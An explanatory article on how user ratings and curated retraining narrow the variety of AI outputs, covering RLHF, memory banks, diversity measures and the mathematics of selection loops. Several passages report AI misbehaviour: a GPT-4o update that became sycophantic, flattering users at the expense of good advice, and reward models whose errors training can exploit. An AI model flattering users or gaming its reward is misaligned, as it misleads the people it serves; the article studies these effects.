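# How User Ratings Narrow the Outputs of AI Systems That Reuse Highly Rated Examples

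## How do user ratings decide what a system reuses?

In selection by rating, people's approval determines which of an AI system's outputs are fed back into it. Image generators, chatbots, coding assistants and recommender systems (programs that choose which songs, films or posts a person sees) can all work this way. A feedback loop forms when ratings shape the system's next outputs and people then rate those too.

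Developers build such loops because the outputs people liked before offer an easy way to predict what they will like next. The same process can cause narrowing, a fall in the variety of a system's outputs in style, substance or both. It can also reinforce raters' mistakes. The size of both effects depends partly on where in the system the ratings enter.

### Outputs and ratings

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other material, partly by chance. A language model, for example, produces text one word or fragment of a word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next fragment and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore produce many different answers, some common and some rare. The possible answers and their probabilities are called the model's distribution.

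Gallego (2026), in *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool*, writes text generation as x ~ p(x | ctx). The model draws the text x from a distribution p that depends on the context ctx, which is everything the model receives as input, including the user's request, any standing instructions and notes from earlier sessions. The distribution also depends on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Ratings can therefore affect later outputs by leading to changes in the weights or by changing what goes into the context.

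A rating here means any signal of approval from a user. Some ratings are explicit, such as a thumbs-up, a score from one to five or a choice between two answers, while others are implied by the user's behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a study of Meta's chatbot, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) count among the usable signals whether the user continues the conversation, the tone of the next message and whether the user comes back the following day. Some specialists prefer a narrower usage. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keeps "ratings" for scores and calls an ordering of several answers a "ranking".

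Ratings record only a small part of what people want. Han and colleagues report that users of Meta's chatbot gave a heart to about 0.1% of its messages. The hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them as a warm way to end a chat. A system that learns from hearts therefore learns mostly from those uses. When users choose between answers, their choice shows only that they preferred one answer to the others on the screen, and as Lambert notes, all the answers, including the chosen one, may have been wrong.

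### Three points of selection

User ratings can determine which data a model trains on. Users of the image generator Midjourney, for example, choose training data without meaning to. A user types a request into a public channel on the chat platform Discord, Midjourney replies with four images, and the user picks one to enlarge. Later sections call the four candidates a choice set. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *JourneyDB*, collected 4,692,751 public images from this channel, with their prompts. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, pointed out that only the enlarged images enter the dataset, so a model that trains on JourneyDB receives the chosen images without any record of the rejected ones.

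Sun and colleagues built JourneyDB mainly to test how well models understand generated pictures, but it has since been used to train image generators too. The generator in *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026) trained from scratch on about 36 million image-text pairs, about 4.3 million of them from JourneyDB. This feedback loop is loose, because the model learned from choices made by another company's users and nearly nine-tenths of its data came from other sources. Ferbach and colleagues mathematically analyzed a much tighter loop, in which a model trains repeatedly on people's picks from its own outputs.

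Ratings can also decide what a system keeps in a memory bank, a store of past episodes, examples or user preferences. The system searches it and adds what it finds to the prompt. Gallego built one out of ordinary text files. An assistant completes a writing task, and a judge criticises the result against a scoring guide that the assistant has not seen. The assistant then turns the criticism into a general rule and saves it. Before the next task, it lists its files, opens those with relevant names and adds their contents to its context before writing. In one case, the judge complained that a paragraph lacked synaesthetic language, and the assistant saved a rule to favour "colors that sound, sounds that taste".

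The notes took effect quickly. Gallego gave three commercial models short runs of related tasks, and after two rounds of feedback their average scores matched or exceeded those the same models got by drafting, criticising and rewriting every answer. In a longer run of twelve mixed tasks, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.78 with feedback and notes and 0.52 without them. The judge was a language model that had a detailed guide and commented on every answer. Real users give patchier feedback, so the notes would probably take effect more slowly with them.

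Commercial assistants keep comparable stores for real people. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on saved memories and past chats, and users may be able to mark a source listed for an answer as relevant or not relevant. In Pulse, a daily briefing that OpenAI decided in 2026 to retire, each user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on cards helped select that user's later topics, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* explains.

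The last way ratings can enter a system is through the reward. In reinforcement learning, a model's output receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make outputs with high rewards more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, derives the reward from human preferences. Lambert divides the process into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow requests. Next, they collect people's comparisons of answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly an output would rate. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them without anyone having to read them, and the scores guide further training.

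Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assigns each answer a score r and sets the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

The chance depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50% with no gap, 55% with a gap of 0.2, and about 88% with a gap of 2.

A reward model copies people's judgement imperfectly, and training on its score alone may favour answers that exploit its errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason why RLHF typically includes a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the model's starting distribution. Developers then maximise

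average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the distribution of the model in training, π_ref is the starting distribution, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref. In practice, training software often estimates the penalty one word or fragment at a time, as β times the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old one. If the tuned model writes a word that is now twice as likely as before, the charge for that word is about 0.69β. A large β holds the model close to its starting point, including whatever variety it had there, and a small β leaves more to the reward.

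OpenAI scores ChatGPT's practice answers with several reward signals, such as whether the answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In April 2025, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to an update of ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them at the expense of good advice.

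### How the three differ

| | Training data | Memory bank | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the weights change? | Yes | No | Yes |
| When does the effect appear? | After the next training run | As early as the next request | With the next version of the model |
| How can one undo it? | Retrain without the data, or return to an older model | Delete the note and its sources | Return to an older model, or change the reward and retrain |
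| Whom does it reach? | Everyone who uses the model | Usually one user | Everyone who uses the model |

The table gives the usual pattern, but changing the weights is not always slow. Han and colleagues needed one to two days on 256 processors for a round of training. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the software company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the result and releases a new version as often as every five hours. At that pace, a user's responses could affect the model they use later the same day.

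Undoing a change to the weights is harder than making one. When OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update, it first spent one night editing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. Returning to the earlier version then took about 24 hours. This was a favorable case, because the company caught the fault within days and had a sound earlier version.

A slower fault is worse because it can reach a later model before anyone finds the cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality also favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins. The reward did not come from user ratings, but the mechanism is the same. The habit spread to answers outside that personality, and answers containing the creatures appeared in the training data of a later model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered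 the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. For its coding product, OpenAI used an instruction in the prompt instead.

Memory is easier to clear, though it may take more than one step. To remove a saved detail, a ChatGPT user has to delete the memory, the chat where the detail first came up, and any other file or summary that contains it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

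One user's data can also affect the system for other users. On personal accounts, OpenAI may use remembered information to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on. Under the policy in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs-up may send the entire conversation into training even if the user has opted out of training in general. One click can therefore shape the user's own assistant and, very slightly, everyone else's. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, and OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default personality could not suit them all.

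### Two styles of story

To see how selection affects a slightly less popular style, suppose an assistant writes quiet and dramatic short stories equally often. When readers compare one story of each kind, they choose the dramatic one 55% of the time. This is a mild preference that is easy to miss, equal to a gap of 0.2 on the Bradley–Terry scale.

In a feedback loop, readers choose from a mix of stories that their earlier choices have already tilted. Their new choices shape the next mix, and the tilt may or may not stop growing. If readers always chose from the original even mix instead, quiet stories could fall from 50% of the output to about 45%, matching readers' taste, and stay there.

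The 55% also doesn't show how preferences vary between readers. Every reader might lean slightly towards drama and pick a quiet story on some days, or 55 readers in a hundred might always want drama and the other 45 always want quiet. If quiet stories disappeared, each reader would lose a little in the first case, but nearly half the audience would have nothing they like in the second. Lambert's list of open problems in RLHF includes whether developers should treat disagreement between raters as noise or as a signal.

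Three effects could follow, and each needs its own test. One is a loss of variety, in which quiet stories would become rare, whether or not readers had good reason to prefer the others. Counting the quiet stories would detect this, without asking anyone which stories are better.

Selection can also amplify raters' errors, with or without a loss of variety. Suppose readers rate dramatic stories higher because they skim, but would prefer the quiet ones after a careful reading. Selection would then reinforce their mistake. If readers also reward needless length, every story might become padded even while both styles keep their old shares. To detect such errors, researchers need a standard other than the original ratings, such as slower reading or independent experts.

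Users may change too. Readers who meet mostly dramatic stories may come to expect drama, or begin to write that way, and the 55% could become 60% even if the stories on offer stayed the same. A study that measured readers' preferences only at the start would miss this. The paid raters who supply comparisons for RLHF may change in the same way, and Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labelling on a person's own preferences among the field's open questions.

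## How can one tell that outputs have narrowed, and whether it matters?

Quiet and dramatic stories are easy to count because there are only two kinds and anyone can recognise them. Real outputs don't come sorted into kinds, so before counting, a researcher has to choose which outputs to compare and decide what makes two of them different. Either choice can change the result.

### Which outputs to compare

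The simplest test is to give the same prompt many times and compare the answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, gave each one to 25 language models 50 times, and measured how alike the answers were, both within each model and between models. These are different kinds of similarity. If ten models each tell a single, different joke, every model is repetitive, but someone who asks all ten hears ten jokes. If the models all draw on the same ten jokes instead, each one's answers vary, but switching between models adds no variety. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, a critical re-examination of that study, therefore distinguish three measures: the average variety within each model, the difference between the models' typical answers, and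 the variety of all the answers pooled.

Repetition across different prompts needs a separate check, because a model might write fifty different plots for a story about a lighthouse and then reuse them for a story about a bakery.

Outputs can also narrow for each user without narrowing overall. Suppose an assistant with a memory bank learns that one user likes dramatic stories and another likes quiet ones. The stories it writes for each user become more alike, while the two sets grow further apart. Measuring variety separately for each user would show the narrowing, but measuring it across everything the assistant wrote might not.

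### Words, distances and kinds

The simplest measures count words. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) computes Distinct-n by dividing the number of different n-word sequences in a batch of answers to one prompt by the total number of sequences. The line "the sea was calm and the sky was calm" has nine words, six of them different, so its Distinct-1 is 6/9, or 0.67. Longer texts score lower because they repeat words like "the". A corrected version divides instead by the number of different sequences expected from the same number of random draws.

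Other measures try to compare meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a list of hundreds of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. Researchers usually average this similarity over all pairs of answers. In Jiang and colleagues' data, the average among one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The averages between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

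This average is convenient but crude. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on artificial data and on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. The tests varied one property at a time: the number of topics in a set, how evenly the sentences were spread across them, or how far apart the topics were. Several measures ranked the sets more reliably than the average over pairs did. None of the 21 responded to only one of the three properties, so a fall in a score doesn't by itself show which kind of variety has decreased.

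Sorting answers into kinds gives figures that are easier to read. Suppose ten answers contain seven of one kind, two of another and one of a third, while another ten split four, three and three. Both sets contain three kinds, but anyone reading through them would notice a difference. Entropy captures it. If p_i is the share of answers that belong to kind i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

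and 2^H is the effective number of kinds, meaning the number of equally common kinds that would have the same entropy. One can also ask how often two answers drawn at random would match. This is the collision probability, the sum of the squared shares, and dividing 1 by it gives another effective number, which puts less weight on rare kinds.

| | Split 7, 2, 1 | Split 4, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds present | 3 | 3 |
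| Share of the commonest kind | 70% | 40% |
| Entropy | 1.16 bits | 1.57 bits |
| Effective kinds, from entropy | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Collision probability | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Effective kinds, from collisions | 1.9 | 2.9 |

Reporting the share of the most common kind also helps. Schaeffer and colleagues note that an effective number near two can come from two equally common kinds or from one very common kind and several rare ones.

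*The Vendi Score* (2022) introduced a way to calculate an effective number without sorting answers into kinds. The method takes a table of the similarities between all n answers, divides it by n, and finds its eigenvalues (numbers that describe how the table breaks up into independent directions). The score is the exponential of the eigenvalues' entropy, calculated using natural logarithms. If answers of the same kind were identical and different kinds had nothing in common, the eigenvalues for the 7, 2, 1 split would be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the score would again be 2.2. The score also accounts for partial similarity, so two answers with a similarity of 0.8 count as about 1.4 answers.

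A more direct approach is to ask whether a second answer would be of any use to someone who had already seen the first. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, used this test to define functional difference. They assembled 100 prompts of their own and 1,000 from real users, all allowing several good answers, and sampled ten answers to each from 20 models. To group the answers, they labelled 1,100 pairs by hand as equivalent or different and trained a small classifier on 1,000 of them. They then compared each new answer with a random member of every existing group, and started a new group if the classifier found no match. Their measure, distinct-k, is the number of groups among k answers.

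GPT-4o averaged 2.88 groups out of ten. When asked for the best car to buy in 2023, it named the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers that the paper prints, while the paper's eight authors named eight different cars in answer to the same question. The scores are out of date because the models are from 2024 and early 2025, but the method still applies. Distinct-k ignores how evenly the answers are spread across groups, so both splits in the table above would score 3.

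### Style and substance

Style here means an output's wording, tone and layout. Substance means what it offers, such as the plot of a story or the car in a recommendation. Variety can rise in one while falling in the other. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of the language model Olmo 3 on story prompts. Between the untuned model and one of the finished ones, a length-corrected measure of word variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so measuring words alone would have shown a large gain in variety.

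Distinct-k can miss a narrowing of style. Under Zhang and colleagues' rules, two stories with the same plot and different character names are equivalent, and differences of tone do not count either. A system could therefore start writing every story in the same voice without lowering its score, as long as the plots stayed different. Embeddings capture different features depending on their training. When Su and colleagues used an embedding model built for style, their measures failed to track differences of topic.

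A diversity measure can also rise without the outputs containing new ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on twelve topics, first plainly and then with instructions such as playing a poet known for startling imagery. With the poet instruction, the number of independent directions in which the pooled embeddings varied rose from about 44 to 120, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The count of ideas is less certain because a language model assigned them, and it failed to classify about twice as many answers under the strongest rewordings.

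Rios-Sialer (2026) argues in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that variety is meaningful only relative to a context, and that the people affected should specify which differences matter to them. For a poetry assistant, the main harm may be a loss of distinct voices. A user comparing treatments for back pain would care far more about a missing treatment than about whether the prose varies.

### What else can move the score

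Output length is the most obvious source of error in measuring variety, because ratings can change it. According to *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026), people often prefer longer answers, and preference tuning lengthens a model's output. Longer text repeats more words, so a measure of word variety that isn't corrected for length falls even if the ideas are as varied as before.

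Sampling temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities before each draw. If a model picks among three answers with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% at a temperature of 1, raising the temperature to 2 changes those probabilities to about 52%, 28% and 20%. The effective number of kinds rises from 2.2 to 2.8, although the model hasn't changed. The usual remedy is to use one temperature throughout, but this isn't perfectly neutral. Karouzos and colleagues ran every model at 0.6, even though the recommended setting for the untuned model is 1.0.

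Bad answers add variety, so a system that stops making mistakes will look narrower. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Meta's very small Llama 3.2 1B produced 6.74 distinct answers out of ten, more than twice as many as GPT-4o. But it scored lower, 2.81 against 3.27, on a measure that counts an answer only if it is both new and good. Where answers can be right or wrong, one can measure variety among the correct ones alone. Karouzos and colleagues did this and found that the result depends on the task. About 83% of the lost variety was also missing among correct answers on a test of following precise instructions, but under 10% was on one coding test.

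The grouping needs checking as well, particularly when a model does it. Zhang and colleagues report in their main text that their classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of held-out pairs, but an appendix gives the figure as 71%. Large language models are more flexible judges, but Schaeffer and colleagues warn that they tend to give higher ratings to text like their own and that their ratings change with the wording of the instructions.

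Even an accurate judge needs rules for answers that fit more than one label. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label what time was compared to in each of 750 answers. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and the effective number of comparisons was 6.2. But 132 of the answers offered several metaphors, and among those that gave only one, the effective number was 1.9.

### When fewer answers are better

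Narrowing may be an improvement. If a model used to name three different cities as Australia's capital and now always names Canberra, users have lost nothing useful. The same is true of much of what ratings remove, including rambling, rudeness and broken code.

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) divides requests into eight types and specifies what a meaningful difference would be for each. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" should get the same correct answer every time, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many correct answers. The number of divisors of 196 is always nine, but a student might want to see more than one way to work it out. Riddles should differ in their creative elements, and advice should differ in the views behind it.

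They then tested whether people see differences in the same way. Eleven people judged 105 pairs of answers, guided only by the question of whether a user would find the two meaningfully different. Their majority verdicts correlated at 0.63 with a vocabulary measure, 0.78 with an embedding measure, and 0.90 to 0.94 with judge models that were told the type of task. The test was small, with five prompts for each of seven types, and the judge models did not have to work out the type themselves. Still, the embedding measure's correlation was only 0.43 on questions with a single right answer, which is a good reason not to use the same measure for every type of task.

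Varying outputs without regard to the task can also cause errors. When Jain and colleagues raised the temperature or used general instructions to vary the answers, models gave about two different answers on average to questions with one correct answer. With instructions fitted to the task, the leading commercial models in the test gave only one answer.

The type of task doesn't always settle whether narrowing matters. Zhang and colleagues observe that one person asked repeatedly for the best car would probably give the same answer each time, while a crowd would name many. It is reasonable to want a model's answers to be consistent for each user and varied across users, but a model that gives everyone the same car achieves only consistency. Agreement on one answer also doesn't help if the answer is wrong. On questions that invite a popular misconception, Karouzos and colleagues found that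 taking the most frequent of 16 answers made every model less accurate than taking a single answer.

### How much variety should there be?

For many tasks the right amount is neither one answer nor as many as possible, and human answers offer a target. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, divide a model's collision probability by that of the people it is meant to imitate:

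R = C(model) / C(people).

An R of 1 means the model's outputs are as varied as people's. Above 1 they are too repetitive, and below 1 they are more varied than people's. If the 7, 2, 1 split came from a model and the 4, 3, 3 split from people, R would be 0.54/0.34, or about 1.6.

Skobelev and colleagues gave four small open models questions from three large opinion surveys and a description of the kind of person answering, then compared their answers with those of real respondents in the same group. Three models gave answers that were too narrow on every survey, with a median R between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth started closest to the human level. The researchers then had the same models write programs and compared the structure of the code with that of solutions people had submitted. The median R for code ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and two of the four models were more varied than the human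 programmers.

Further training on human answers moved the models towards 1, whether they had started above or below it. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every median was within 10% of the human level. Training on fewer examples could increase the error. The model that had started closest to the target rose to 2.22 on one survey before it recovered. Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the gap between the human and model collision probabilities is at most the square root of KL(p ‖ q), where p is the human distribution and q the model's. A divergence of 0.01 therefore allows a gap of at most 0.1.

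This is strong evidence that training does not have to narrow a model, but it concerns training on what people said, whereas selecting by rating gives the model a filtered sample. If users wrote quiet and dramatic stories equally often but mostly picked the dramatic ones, a model that copied their picks perfectly would have an R of 1 against the picks but still write a narrower range of stories than the users did. An R of 1 also doesn't guarantee that the model gives the same answers as people, since it can split its answers 4, 3, 3 over the wrong three options.

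### What a fair test needs

A similarity score means little without a suitable baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, whose average similarities were above 0.8, with pairs drawn at random from all the answers, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. But most of the random pairs answer different questions, and Jiang and colleagues note in the current version of their paper that these pairs only give a sense of the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues used a closer baseline of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs did so two to three times as often, so some repetition remains, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

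Neither team reports human answers to the same prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect them for three prompts but dropped the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Without human answers, nobody can tell whether the models' frequent use of rivers is a fault or reproduces a long-standing human habit.

To test a feedback loop, researchers could start with two copies of the same system. One would reuse the outputs that people rated highly, and the other would reuse an equal number picked at random. The random copy is needed because retraining a model on its own outputs can remove rare cases even without ratings. After each round, both copies would answer the same new prompts, equally often and at the same temperature. The researchers should fix those prompts in advance and include several types of task, since a single striking example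 can mislead. The topic of Jiang and colleagues' best-known figure, "time", was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

People who don't know which copy wrote each answer would then group the answers by substance and, separately, by style. Other people, who had no part in the original ratings, would judge the answers' quality. If the copy guided by ratings no longer produces some kinds of answers that these judges consider good, and that people given the same prompts still produce, the ratings have deprived users of useful answers.

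## What happens when a model is retrained on the outputs people picked?

Curated retraining means training a model on the earlier outputs of its own that people preferred. Few commercial systems have such a direct feedback loop, but it is the easiest kind to analyse because a single formula gives the effect of each round. Ferbach and colleagues derived that formula and worked out what the loop eventually produces. They assumed that people's preferences stay fixed, although exposure to the outputs may change them.

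### The selection formula

In each round, the model produces a choice set of K outputs, and a user picks one. The chance of picking output x is proportional to e^(r(x)), where r(x) is the reward, a measure of how much people like x. When K is 2, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. Developers then train the next model only on the picked outputs.

Suppose that there are unlimited picks and that the next model copies their distribution exactly. Each output's new probability is then its old probability times a selection factor H:

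p_new(x) = p_old(x) × H(x),

H(x) = average of K e^(r(x)) / (e^(r(x)) + e^(r(x₂)) + … + e^(r(x_K))).

Here x₂ to x_K are the other outputs in the choice set, and the average runs over all the sets the model might produce. The factor is K times the chance that x wins. An output that wins one time in K has a factor of 1 and keeps its share. An output that always won would have a factor of K, so no output can become more than K times as common in one round, and small choice sets slow the process.

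As K grows, the luck of the draw matters less, because the rivals in every set come to resemble the model's output as a whole. The factor then approaches

H(x) = e^(r(x)) / (mean of e^r over the model's outputs).

Training on the picked outputs is enough to cause all of this, even if the developers don't know the reward and didn't keep the rejected outputs.

### Two styles, round by round

Take the assistant that writes quiet and dramatic stories, with readers who prefer the dramatic one in 55% of mixed pairs. Let p be the share of dramatic stories, and let each reader choose between two stories drawn at random. Both are dramatic with probability p², and then the pick is dramatic whatever the reader does. The pair is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p), and then the dramatic story wins 55% of the time. So

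p_new = p² + 0.55 × 2p(1 − p) = p + 0.1p(1 − p).

Starting from an even mix, the first round raises the share of dramatic stories to only 52.5%, because half the pairs offer no choice of style. Later rounds raise it further. When people choose from very large sets, each round multiplies the ratio of dramatic to quiet stories by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22.

| Stories in each choice set | Dramatic share after 1 round | After 10 rounds | Rounds needed to reach 90% |
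|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.5% | 73% | 22 |
| 4 | 53.8% | 82% | 15 |
| Very many | 55% | 88% | 11 |

In every row, the share of quiet stories falls toward zero, even though a 45% share would match readers' taste. With pairs, the dramatic share reaches 99% after about 45 rounds. A weaker preference only delays this. If readers chose the dramatic story 50.5% of the time, a preference too small for any ordinary survey to detect, dramatic stories would reach 90% after about 220 rounds.

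### Why the average reward keeps rising

Ferbach and colleagues track the average of w = e^r, the weight that decides the picks. With very large choice sets, each round multiplies an output's probability by w divided by the mean of w. The new mean is therefore the mean of w² divided by the mean of w, which one can rewrite as

new mean = old mean + variance of w / old mean.

The gain comes entirely from the variance in reward. If all outputs have the same reward, picking among them doesn't change the average, and if their rewards differ a great deal, the gain is large. In the story example, the weights are 1.22 and 1. At an even mix, one round with very large sets raises the mean from 1.111 to 1.122. Once 99% of the stories are dramatic, the gain is less than a twentieth of that.

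For smaller sets, Ferbach and colleagues proved that the gain is at least (K − 1)/K times the variance, divided by the highest weight any output has. The mean can't rise above that weight, so the gains have a finite sum. Each gain is at least a fixed multiple of that round's variance, so the variances also have a finite sum and must shrink towards zero. Outputs near the highest weight never lose share, so the variance can't approach zero while worse outputs keep a share. The loop therefore ends with only the outputs that earn the highest reward the starting model could reach.

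The same algebra links retraining to RLHF. After t rounds with very large sets, an output's probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(t·r). In the best solution to the RLHF objective, derived in the next section, it is proportional to the original probability times e^(r/β). The two match when the KL penalty strength β equals 1/t, so ten rounds of picking correspond to a β of 0.1 and twenty rounds to 0.05. Each extra round therefore lets the model move further from its starting distribution, as lowering β would, without anyone changing a setting.

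### What ideal selection leaves alone

Repeated retraining eliminates variance in the reward, but outputs can still differ in many ways that ratings do not reflect. Two outputs with the same reward have the same selection factor, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the model converges to its original distribution, restricted to the highest-reward outputs and rescaled, provided that the starting model gives those outputs some probability. Suppose readers prefer dramatic stories to quiet ones but don't care whether they take place at sea or in cities. If the model's dramatic stories are split evenly between the two settings at the start, they will still be split evenly after the quiet stories disappear.

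This protection is limited, because a feature that no rater cares about can be correlated with one that raters do care about. Suppose half of the stories are quiet and half are dramatic, and that 80% of the quiet ones but only 20% of the dramatic ones take place in the countryside. Half of all stories are then rural. As the quiet ones disappear, the rural share falls to 20%, even though no rater chose a story for its setting.

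The result also depends on what produces the 55%. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) let raters disagree, but their model draws each deviation from the average taste separately for every output in a set, so a rater who likes one quiet story is no more likely to like the next. The deviations average out, and the outputs with the highest average appeal still come to dominate.

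*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri et al., 2026) considers two groups with fixed preferences, one of which picks from each set of outputs. It proves that if the sets are very large and the groups' preferences differ enough, the retrained model keeps producing both groups' favourites, in proportions close to the share of sets each group picks from.

Whether quiet stories survive depends on how many stories each reader chooses from. Suppose 55 readers in a hundred always pick a dramatic story when one is available, and the other 45 always pick a quiet one. With pairs, readers can act on their taste only when the pair is mixed, and they then pick the dramatic story 55% of the time. If p is the dramatic share, it grows by 0.1p(1 − p) each round, as before, and quiet stories die out. With four stories in each set, the dramatic share settles near 59%, and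 with very many it settles at 55%.

When quiet stories are rare, the chance that a set of K stories contains one is about K times their share, and 45% of readers will then pick it. Each round therefore multiplies the quiet share by about 0.45K, so the share shrinks with pairs and grows with any larger set. A less common taste needs larger sets to survive, and one held by one reader in ten would need K to be more than ten.

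### What finite samples and imperfect models remove

Real training uses a limited number of picks, so chance can remove kinds of output that no rater disliked. If a kind of output makes up 0.1% of what a model produces and the next model trains on 2,500 outputs, the sample will contain none of that kind about 8% of the time. If the next model gives no probability to kinds of output missing from its training sample, it will never produce that kind.

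Population geneticists call this process Wright–Fisher drift, the random change in a gene's frequency when each generation is a finite sample of the one before. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) applies it to simple language models that count word sequences. Averaged over many runs, a rare phrase keeps its share from one generation to the next. In any single run, however, its share changes randomly, and a phrase that reaches zero does not return. The rarest phrases are the most likely to be lost this way.

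Drift is slow for common kinds of output. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) notes that each resampling removes on average 1/N of the current diversity, where N is the sample size. If diversity means the chance that two random outputs differ, ten rounds remove about 0.4% of it with 2,500 samples and nearly 10% with 100. Total collapse can take about as many rounds as there are samples, so it is more useful to know how many distinct words survive a given number of rounds, which *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) bounds.

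Neural networks don't copy their training data exactly, which can help or hurt. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compared two small sequence generators with pure drift. Both generators assigned some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost variety more slowly than expected from drift alone, but they also preserved spurious items.

An early experiment on language models shows that other causes can reduce variety much faster than ratings do. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained a model with 10.6 million parameters on 10,000 true logical expressions, such as "not (True and False)". They sampled 10,000 new expressions from it, trained a fresh model on those, and repeated this for 50 generations without any ratings. About 80% of the first model's expressions were true, and by the sixth generation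 all of them were. Variety fell over the generations, and from generation 39 the model produced only one expression.

The number of distinct expressions was a late indicator of narrowing. It held steady for about ten generations while the average difference between expressions was already falling steeply, then dropped to around 400 by generation 15 and below ten by generation 21.

Sampling alone can't explain this speed, since drift with 10,000 samples would take thousands of generations. A likelier cause is that Briesch and colleagues drew the expressions at a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely words even more likely. If each model copied its training data perfectly, a word with a 60% chance of being chosen over one alternative would have a 98% chance after ten rounds. This would also explain the rising accuracy, because most of the first model's expressions were true and a temperature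 below 1 favours the majority. In further runs that started from only false expressions, the models moved towards producing only false ones. Of five runs that started from half true and half false expressions, two moved towards all true, one moved towards all false, and two stayed balanced for the ten generations tested.

A retraining loop can lose variety, and look as if it is improving, before anyone has rated its outputs. But most of the main results each come from a single run with a tiny artificial language.

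### How reference data holds the loop in place

Reference data is material from outside the loop, such as human-made work, that developers mix in at each round. If α is its share of the training data, the formula becomes

p_new(x) = α p_ref(x) + (1 − α) p_old(x) H(x).

Suppose half of each round's stories come from fixed reference data, split evenly between quiet and dramatic stories, and the other half are readers' picks from pairs. The dramatic share rises until the effects of the picks and the reference data balance, near 52.5%. If readers choose from very large sets instead of pairs, it settles near 55%. The tilt is stronger with less reference data. With pairs, dramatic stories reach 69% when reference data makes up 10% of each round, and 95% when it makes up 1%. But the quiet style can't disappear in any of these cases, because its share never falls below α (the fraction of each round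 that is reference data) times its share in the reference data.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the mixed loop keeps some of the benefit of selection, because a model that starts at the reference distribution has an average reward (again on the scale of e^r) above its starting level in every later round. They also proved a limit on how far the model can move. If the reference share is above 1 − 1/K, the KL divergence from the reference distribution never exceeds −log(1 − λ(K − 1)), where λ is the ratio of picks to reference data.

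The bound is loose. With pairs and 60% reference data, it allows a divergence of 1.1, while the story example settles at about 0.0006. It also applies only when reference data makes up more than half of the data for pairs, or more than three-quarters for sets of four. The story example still settles with exactly half reference data, which is just outside the guarantee.

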